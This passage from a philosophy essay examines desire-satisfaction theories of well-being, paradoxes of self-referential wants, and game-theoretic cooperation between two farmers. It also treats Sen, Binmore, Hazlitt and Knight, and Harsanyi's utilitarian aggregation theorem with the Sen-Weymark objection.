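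- If his life is going badly, his second want is fulfilled, and his total is −5 + 10 = +5. But then his life is going well.
- If his life is not going badly, his second want is frustrated, and his total is −5 − 10 = −15. But then his life is going badly.

So on the simple theory, his life goes badly if and only if it doesn't. Someone with more than two wants could be in the same position if the rest of his wants added up to −5.

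We might try to exclude this want on the ground that his life's going badly isn't worth wanting. But Bradley thinks a man who has done terrible things could admirably want to suffer for them. Excluding wants about one's other wants doesn't help either, since a smoker who wants to lose her craving seems better off when she loses it. Bradley also shows that excluding wants about one's whole life would not be enough. Suppose a man lives for two days and has one want on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday to go badly, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to go well. If Tuesday goes well, Wednesday must go badly, so his Wednesday want is frustrated and Tuesday did not go well. If Tuesday goes badly, Wednesday must go well, so his Wednesday want is satisfied and Tuesday went well.

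Heathwood answers that everybody has this problem. Imagine a person who wants more of his wants, weighted by strength, to be frustrated than fulfilled. With suitable numbers, this want is fulfilled if and only if it isn't, and we can show this without mentioning well-being. Whatever solves this paradox should also solve the one about well-being. A natural solution is that nobody can have such a want, at least in the circumstances that lead to a contradiction.

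Bradley is willing to suppose that nobody can have that peculiar want. But if the desire-satisfaction theory is true, Epimenides cannot have his want either, and there seems to be nothing peculiar about it, since people who hate themselves do want their lives to go badly. Hedonists have no difficulty with such people, because someone can want more pain than pleasure and get it.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, has a more attractive solution. He suggests that some wants can be partly fulfilled. A man who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has nearly got what he wanted. Suppose that well-being at any moment can range from −40 to 40, and that the want to be badly off is completely fulfilled at −40, completely frustrated at 40, and in proportion between them. At a level of well-being $W$, it is then fulfilled to degree $-W/40$. With Bradley's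 figures,

$$W = -5 + 10\left(-\frac{W}{40}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad W = -4 .$$

Epimenides is badly off, and his want to be badly off is fulfilled to degree 0.1, which adds 1 to the −5, so there is no contradiction. The numbers −40 and 40 are arbitrary, but Skow shows that a consistent answer always exists as long as the degree of fulfilment changes smoothly with well-being.

The drawback is that Skow has to deny that anyone can have an all-or-nothing want to be badly off, one that any total below zero would completely fulfil. He doubts that people can tell by introspection whether their wants are like that. He may be right, but someone could surely say they wanted their life to be worse than neutral and didn't care by how much.

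Another way out is to replace wants with judgments. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that what is good for people depends on what they coherently judge to be good for them, and it is incoherent to judge that it would be good for you if your life went badly for you. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, constructs a case that does not rely on such a judgment. Pythagoras distrusts the number ten, so he judges that it would be good for him to obtain fewer than ten of the things he judges good for him. Over his life he has obtained exactly nine of the others, and his gains and losses so far cancel out. If he has obtained this one too, the total is ten, so he has not obtained it. If he has not obtained it, the total is only nine, which is fewer than ten, so he has.

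Few people resemble Pythagoras, and a theory could be acceptable despite a few strange cases if it did better than its rivals everywhere else. But the paradoxes show that claiming there is "no better account" requires comparing the drawbacks of each theory. A desire-satisfaction theorist has to revise the ordinary view of what people can want, or of what it is to get what they want, and a hedonist does not.

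### How the rivals compare

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for people and only pain is bad. On life-satisfaction theories, a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied with it as a whole. L. W. Sumner adds that the satisfaction must be informed and reflect values that are really the person's own. Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, that benefit people whether or not they want them. The other main rival to the want-satisfaction account is Aristotle's view that the human good is excellent rational activity.

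None of these theories fits all our judgments. Hedonism implies that the deceived businessman has an excellent life, as does a life-satisfaction theory without Sumner's conditions. The experience machine raises the same difficulty. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose one aim is to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If he loves doing it and is satisfied with his life, hedonists, life-satisfaction theorists and desire-satisfaction theorists must all say he is doing well. Aristotle and most objective-list theorists can deny it. Heathwood replies that the man's life lacks excellence but not well-being, and that we would harm him by making him stop. The second point is persuasive, but it shows only that he is better off counting grass than being stopped. He might have been better off still if he had come to care about something else. Aristotle's account, however, implies that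 a man with a severe intellectual disability has almost no share in the human good, which is hard to believe if he enjoys his days and loves his family.

The desire-satisfaction theory better explains why things are good for someone. An objective-list theorist may have no reason to give for including knowledge on the list, except that it belongs there. But every theory's explanations stop somewhere. Van Weelden notes that if the good consists in wanting something and getting it, then every such combination is good for Ronnie whether or not he cares about having fulfilled wants, and no further fact explains why. That version of the theory looks like an objective list with one item. The version on which dancing itself is good for Ronnie because he wants to dance avoids this problem and is the better explanation. Aristotle also has an explanation, but it depends on the disputed premise that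 human beings have a function.

Life-satisfaction theories are the easiest to use for comparing the possible lives of one person, because we can ask people to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10. But their answers may depend on whom they compare themselves with, and we can't ask them about lives they didn't lead. Hedonists have to add up pleasures of very different kinds. Desire-satisfaction theorists could use the utilities of decision theory, but these represent all of a person's preferences, including the father's preference for dying. They also represent preferences at only one time, and preferences change. Heathwood imagines a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday and is terrified of it when the day comes. It seems best for him to stay on the ground, even though he wanted to jump for so long. But if he would then regret it for years, perhaps he should have jumped.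 Objective-list theorists are in a worse position, since somebody has to decide how much knowledge is worth how much friendship.

The theory is weakest as a guide for people who don't yet know what they want. For example, it doesn't help the woman in the opera class decide whether opera is worth loving. A hedonist can at least tell her to find out whether she would enjoy it more than the alternatives, and an objective-list theorist can tell her to consider whether it would deepen her understanding or bring her friends. Most of us also suppose, when we choose a career, that we should want the one that would be good for us. The desire-satisfaction theorist has to reverse this and say that a career would be good for us because we want it.

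Carrier's version of the reply faces these comparisons too. If the satisfaction that people desire for itself is a feeling, he must answer the case of the businessman, as the hedonist must, and if it is fulfilment, he must answer Parfit's case of the stranger. Either way, he would also need a reason to think that what people ultimately desire is what is good for them, which Mill's proof lacked.

The reply also leaves out theories that combine wanting with something else. On one such theory, a thing benefits people only if it is worth having and they are attracted to it. This would explain why friends do not benefit a man who is truly indifferent to them, and why the grass counter could be doing better. Its defenders must say what is worth having, and they may struggle to explain what is good for a baby. But these difficulties are similar in kind to the desire-satisfaction theorist's own,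 and no worse than having to decide whether Parfit gains from a recovery he never hears about.

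## From one person's wants to everyone's

An account of what is good for one person doesn't imply that he should care about anyone else's good. Mill's proof moved from each person's happiness to the general happiness in a single step. A two-player game makes the gap between the two easier to see.

Ruth and Martin farm neighboring fields that drain into the same ditch. Each can spend a day clearing it or stay at home. The table gives Ruth's payoff first and Martin's second, and 4 marks the outcome a farmer wants most.

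| | Martin clears | Martin stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth clears | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ruth stays at home | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Martin clears the ditch, Ruth gets 4 by staying at home and 3 by joining him. If he stays at home, she gets 2 by staying at home and 1 by working alone. So Ruth satisfies her own wants better by staying at home, whatever Martin does, and the same is true for him. They both end up with 2, although they could both have had 3 by clearing the ditch together.

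Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call clearing the ditch "cooperating" and staying at home "defecting", a word that *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* describes as perhaps somewhat pejorative. The players need not be selfish. Ruth may want her harvest money for a hospital, and Martin may want his for a school. If each cares only about one cause, the numbers can stay the same, and the hospital and the school both get less than they would if Ruth and Martin cooperated.

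Each farmer tries to satisfy his or her own wants, and each gets less satisfaction than they could have had. Having wants of her own also gives Ruth no reason to care whether Martin's field floods. If we say that everyone should try to satisfy everyone's wants, we are proposing a new aim, and we need to give her a reason to adopt it.

A familiar reason is "What if everybody did that?" *Immanuel Kant and my mother* finds this argument in Spinoza, who thought that reason could not recommend treachery to one man in danger of death without recommending it to all men, and in Kant's rule that we should act only on maxims we could will as universal laws. The paper replies that if my bad behavior won't affect anyone else's, it is hard to see why I should care what would happen if it did. That is correct as long as Ruth is asking only how to get what she wants. But Kant did not offer his rule as advice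 about that, and anyone who relies on it has added a moral premise to the claim about wants.

### Sen and Binmore on commitment

Many people would clear the ditch anyway. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argues that economists describe such people badly, because they define a person's preferences by her choices and her utility by her preferences. Under these definitions, if her choices are consistent, she appears to be maximizing her own utility even if she is "a raving altruist".

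Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment, a difference this description obscures. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare is at stake. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment, which Sen says "drives a wedge" between what people choose and their own welfare. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* explains that committed people follow a rule they regard as inviolable, even when breaking it would serve their own goals better.

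So Ruth might clear the ditch because she gave her word, even though she would rather stay at home and let Martin do it. If Martin does the same, they each get 3. According to Mark Peacock, Sen stressed that players who follow a moral rule can do better by their "true" preferences than players who act on those preferences directly.

The economist Ken Binmore would say that Ruth is not playing a prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he treats payoffs as a record of the preferences that players reveal in their choices, and he does not let theorists adjust the payoffs while analyzing the game. If Ruth would rather keep her word than stay at home while Martin works, we should have given her 4 for clearing the ditch with him and 3 for letting him do it alone. Clearing it is then her best reply if he clears it too. Binmore (2006) argues that in any game, a game theorist can only seek his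 best reply to the other players' strategies.

Part of this dispute is verbal. Sen and Binmore could agree about everything Ruth does, thinks and feels, and still disagree about whether her sense of duty counts as a preference. If "prefers" means "is disposed to choose", nobody can knowingly choose against their preferences, and Binmore is right by definition. If Ruth's preferences are only about how well she and her farm do, Sen is right that she can knowingly choose against them.

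What moved Ruth is a question of fact, not just of wording. Suppose Martin releases her from her promise. If she was only keeping her word, she will stay at home, and if she cared about his crop, she will turn up with her spade. The corrected payoffs fit either motive, so we would have to find out which she had in some other way. Her motive matters because an economist who infers from her choice that clearing the ditch made her better off may be mistaken. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, his view of what he should do, and what he actually does. Sen says that a man who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

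Binmore's way of speaking also has a drawback. If the numbers already include everything that could move Ruth, telling her that a rational player defects gives her no advice. It would be advice if the numbers stood for tons of wheat, since she would get more wheat by staying at home whatever Martin did. But then she could reasonably reply that she cares about things besides wheat.

### Whether long-run interests converge

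Hazlitt would point out that Ruth and Martin have to live next to each other for years. He thinks that a person's long-run interests, rightly understood, coincide with society's "almost if not quite to the point of identity". He therefore judges actions by whether they promote social cooperation, and named his system Cooperatism.

Game theory gives him some support. Suppose the ditch silts up every year, and each farmer goes on clearing it until the other fails to, and then never clears it again. Let $\delta$ be how much next year's payoff matters to Ruth compared with this year's, and treat the payoffs as amounts that we can add. She gets 3 every year if she keeps clearing the ditch. If she stops, she gets 4 once and 2 every year afterwards. It is worth her while to keep going if

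$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac12 .$$

So if next year matters to her at least half as much as this year, she should clear the ditch for her own sake. This argument doesn't depend on any definition of the ultimate end.

But Ruth has nothing to gain from clearing the ditch in the autumn before she sells the farm, or in any year when Martin can't tell whether she did her share. In his 1972 preface, Hazlitt accepts that moral rules sometimes require "a real sacrifice" of a person's immediate interests. He compares this to keeping a valid contract that has turned out to be costly, and says people must make the sacrifice because it is so important to keep the rules inviolate. One lapse by Ruth won't destroy the rule, though, and she is about to leave anyway. So Hazlitt needs the premise that people ought to do their part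 in rules that benefit everybody. That premise is plausible, but it is not a fact about how Ruth can best satisfy her wants.

Knight was less confident that interests converge even in the long run. In *Abstract Economics as Absolute Ethics*, a review of Hazlitt's book, Knight (1966) says that men contend as well as cooperate. He was not a socialist, and thought that workers and consumers in a market usually have far more freedom to go elsewhere than citizens of a state do. But he thought rivalry came more naturally to people than rational cooperation. If Ruth and Martin each want the best farm in the valley, no rule will satisfy them both.

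Knight also thinks Hazlitt ignores power. He sees freedom as the freedom to use whatever power one already has, so it is worth little to people who have none. Those who have more can use it to get still more, then leave it to their children. Suppose Ruth's field is uphill and drains by itself. Martin now needs her help, but she doesn't need his. According to Hazlitt, strong people would only hurt themselves by oppressing weaker ones, because everyone gains from cooperation. Ruth may well prefer a deal to no deal, but she can hold out for terms that leave Martin barely better off. People not yet born are in a worse position, since they "cannot co-operate with the living". Every farmer now alive might benefit from a rule that let them exhaust the soil.

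Markets do not remove this difficulty. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth showed that, on certain assumptions, self-interested traders in a competitive market reach an outcome that no group of them could improve on by trading among themselves. Sen observes that a person who starts with very little may still be poor after all the trading. Edgeworth thought that competition should be supplemented by arbitration, and that the arbitrator should aim for the greatest total utility.

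Knight's remaining complaint is that Hazlitt reduces valuing to desiring. Knight says that when interests conflict, merely asserting them makes the conflict worse. If Martin says he wants a better deal, Ruth can reply that she does too. But if he says the deal is unfair, she can dispute that, and she might come to agree with him against her own interest. Knight also argues that everybody judges other people's tastes and motives as better or worse, and that this conclusively shows values are objective. It shows only that people treat values as objective, since they could all be mistaken. But he seems right that people need some standard besides their wants to settle a conflict between those wants by discussion.

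### Adding up different people's wants

Preference utilitarians do have a standard. They think that the right act or rule is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total, counting everyone's equally. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, divides textbook utilitarianism into hedonism about well-being, the addition of different people's well-being, and the claim that we ought to produce the best outcome. Preference utilitarians replace hedonism with the desire-satisfaction theory and keep the rest. They therefore add several premises to the claim that people act to satisfy their wants:

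- A person's good consists in the satisfaction of his preferences.
- The goodness of an outcome depends only on how good it is for each person, and everyone counts equally.
- We find out how good it is overall by adding.
- People ought to bring about the best outcome they can.

Someone could accept the definition of the ultimate end and reject all four. Even the classical utilitarians gave little argument for adding. Greaves points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person, but never explained why they should do this rather than, say, give extra weight to people who are badly off.

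Some preference utilitarians don't count every preference. The economist John Harsanyi, the view's best-known defender, excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. But a sadist's wants are still wants, so Harsanyi needed a moral reason other than the satisfaction of wants to exclude them.

To add people's satisfactions, we also have to compare them. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins denied that such comparisons are scientific. We can see that Ruth chooses bread over beer and that Martin chooses beer over bread, but we can't see from this which of them gets more satisfaction. The utility functions of decision theory don't solve this, because the zero and the unit on each person's scale are arbitrary. In the ditch game, the payoffs add up to 6 if both farmers clear the ditch and to 5 if only Ruth does. If we multiply all of Martin's payoffs by ten, they still represent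 his preferences correctly, but the total is now 33 if both work and 41 if Ruth works alone.

Some comparisons still seem easy. A man with a broken leg is surely worse off than one who has lost his umbrella. Robbins could accept this as a value judgment while denying that economists can establish it as a fact. If satisfaction is a feeling, though, there may be a fact to establish. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) describe a method they trace to Edgeworth, which counts how many just-noticeable steps of pleasure a person is above a neutral state. The method assumes that each step is worth the same to everyone, and it implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same pay rise. It cannot measure the fulfilment of a want if the person never learns that the want was fulfilled.

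### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument for adding that does not assume it at the start. In Greaves's version it has three premises, all about lotteries over outcomes:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies those axioms too.
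3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The third premise is a version of what economists call the Pareto principle. Harsanyi stated his premises in terms of what people prefer, which comes to the same thing if a person's good is the satisfaction of his preferences. He proved that if all three are true, we can choose a utility function $u_i$ for each person $i$ such that the overall value of a lottery is

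$$\sum_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people and some fruit, and their reasoning works equally well for the farmers. Let $W(r, m)$ be the overall value of giving Ruth $r$ and Martin $m$. Write 0 for getting nothing, and set $W(0,0) = 0$. Now consider two ways of using a coin:

- *Together:* on heads Ruth gets $r$ and Martin gets $m$, and on tails they both get nothing.
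- *Apart:* on heads Ruth gets $r$ and Martin gets nothing, and on tails Martin gets $m$ and Ruth gets nothing.

Ruth has the same half chance of $r$ either way, and Martin has the same half chance of $m$. By the Pareto principle, the two lotteries are equally good overall. Their expected values must therefore be equal:

$$\tfrac12 W(r,m) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(r,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,m),$$

and so $W(r,m) = W(r,0) + W(0,m)$. When Martin is certain to get nothing, only Ruth's good is at stake, so the overall ranking has to match hers. That makes $W(r,0)$ equal to her utility multiplied by some positive weight $a$, if we put the zero of her scale at getting nothing. The same reasoning gives Martin a weight $b$, and

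$$W(r,m) = a\,u_{\text{Ruth}}(r) + b\,u_{\text{Martin}}(m).$$

The proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ruth with any outcome for Martin. The result is still striking, because none of the premises involves adding one person's good to another's.

People who care about equality have reason to doubt the premises. *Together* always leaves the farmers with equal fortunes if $r$ and $m$ are equally valuable, while *Apart* always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who thinks equality is good in itself will prefer *Together* and so reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to the overall ranking. Suppose that Ruth and Martin both need a kidney and there is only one. If giving it to Ruth would be exactly as good as giving it to Martin, the second premise implies that tossing a coin would be no better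 than giving it to Ruth, but many people think the coin toss would be fairer.

The theorem also doesn't fix the weights. Someone who counted Ruth's utility twice as heavily as Martin's could satisfy all three premises. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which implies that an outcome would be just as good if Ruth and Martin swapped levels of well-being. That principle makes sense only if we can already compare the farmers' levels of well-being. Harsanyi thought that people who satisfy his premises must act as if they made such comparisons, even if they lack the facts to support them. Even if that is so, it doesn't settle which comparisons they should make, so Robbins's problem remains.

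### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Even if we solve that problem and give everyone the same weight, Harsanyi has not proved utilitarianism, according to an objection that Sen raised in the 1970s and the economist John Weymark later formalized. The utilities in the theorem represent which lotteries are better for a person, but they don't necessarily measure how much well-being the person has.

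Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. We can give two people a welfare of 4 each, or give one 0 and the other 9.

| | Welfare | Total welfare | Utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome | 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Unequal outcome | 0 and 9 | 9 | 0 and 3 | 3 |

The equal outcome has more total utility, by 4 to 3, and the unequal outcome has more total welfare, by 9 to 8. Harsanyi's premises imply that we should choose the equal outcome. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare would choose the unequal one. Philosophers call someone who chooses by utility here a prioritarian, because she gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

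Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the theorem is interesting even if Sen is right. Suppose a person can either have a welfare of 4 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 9. The coin toss has a higher expected welfare (4.5) but a lower expected utility (1.5, compared with 2), so the certain 4 is better for her. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, being cautious with one person's welfare goes together with giving priority to the worse off. A utilitarian about welfare must hold that such caution is never called for, and that playing double or quits with her well-being is just as good for someone as keeping what she has. Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis and thinks it looks implausible at first.

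Harsanyi did not really answer Sen. He said that Sen wanted to use people's utilities to represent their interests while refusing to call them welfare, and called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". His defenders have done better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that because impartiality forces the same attitude to risk on everybody, a neutral attitude seems the natural choice. This is not very convincing, since everybody could equally well be slightly cautious. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find it incredible that everyone must share one attitude, and that might be a reason to doubt the premises instead.

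Broome suggests, more boldly, that there may be no definite amounts of well-being until we define them, and that we can use utility to do so. Greaves develops a related idea by comparing well-being to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. She argues that before the 1940s "well-being" was indeterminate in a similar way. People could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but what they meant by the word didn't settle exactly how much better. If so, there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He gave the word a precise meaning and showed that, in this sense, a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his premises. Greaves thinks he should have said he was doing this, but she calls the objection "a semantic storm in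 a teacup".

The known alternatives give her some support, because each depends on an assumption. We could measure how good a state of health is by how many years in it are worth one year in perfect health, but that assumes each extra year in the state adds the same amount of good. We could instead ask how many people we would have to put in that state to do as much good as giving one person perfect health, but that assumes we can add up different people's well-being, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove.

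Greaves may well be right about the word "well-being". But a doctor who can leave two patients in fair health, or make one well and the other very ill, still has to choose. If she accepts Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, she must decide how much risk of serious illness it would be right to accept for a single patient. Deciding what to call the result won't answer that moral question. Harsanyi's definition can also mislead people in the same way as Hazlitt's definition of happiness. A reader who takes "well-being" to mean how satisfied people feel will wrongly think the argument proves that we should maximize that feeling.

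In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded to Broome and Mathias Risse that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but did not think this feature rescued Harsanyi's interpretation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) responded to Sen by adding assumptions that give the theorem's conclusion a utilitarian meaning, thereby conceding that Harsanyi's own premises were not enough.

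*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* takes the opposite approach and assumes less. It objects that Harsanyi's utilitarianism requires precise information about welfare and probabilities that we seldom have. Its theorems drop the axioms of expected utility, including completeness, but keep the requirement that everyone be treated alike. Roughly, we compare two distributions by asking which would be better for one person who had an equal chance of ending up in anybody's place. If that question has no answer, there may also be no answer to which distribution is better for society.

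### Creating new wants

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed group of people. A preference utilitarian also has to decide whether creating new people whose wants we could satisfy does any good. Suppose a couple could have a child who would have a hundred equally strong wants, 99 of them fulfilled and one frustrated. If a fulfilled want adds as much as a frustrated one subtracts, her life adds 98 to the total. If fulfilling a want only avoids harm, as Fehige holds, her life subtracts 1, so it would be better not to have her unless other people's wants outweigh this.

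Few people will accept that conclusion. But if new satisfied wants do count as a gain, filling the world with people who wanted only for trees to be green would be an improvement. The claim that everyone acts to satisfy his own wants doesn't help the couple decide, because a child they never have will not want anything.
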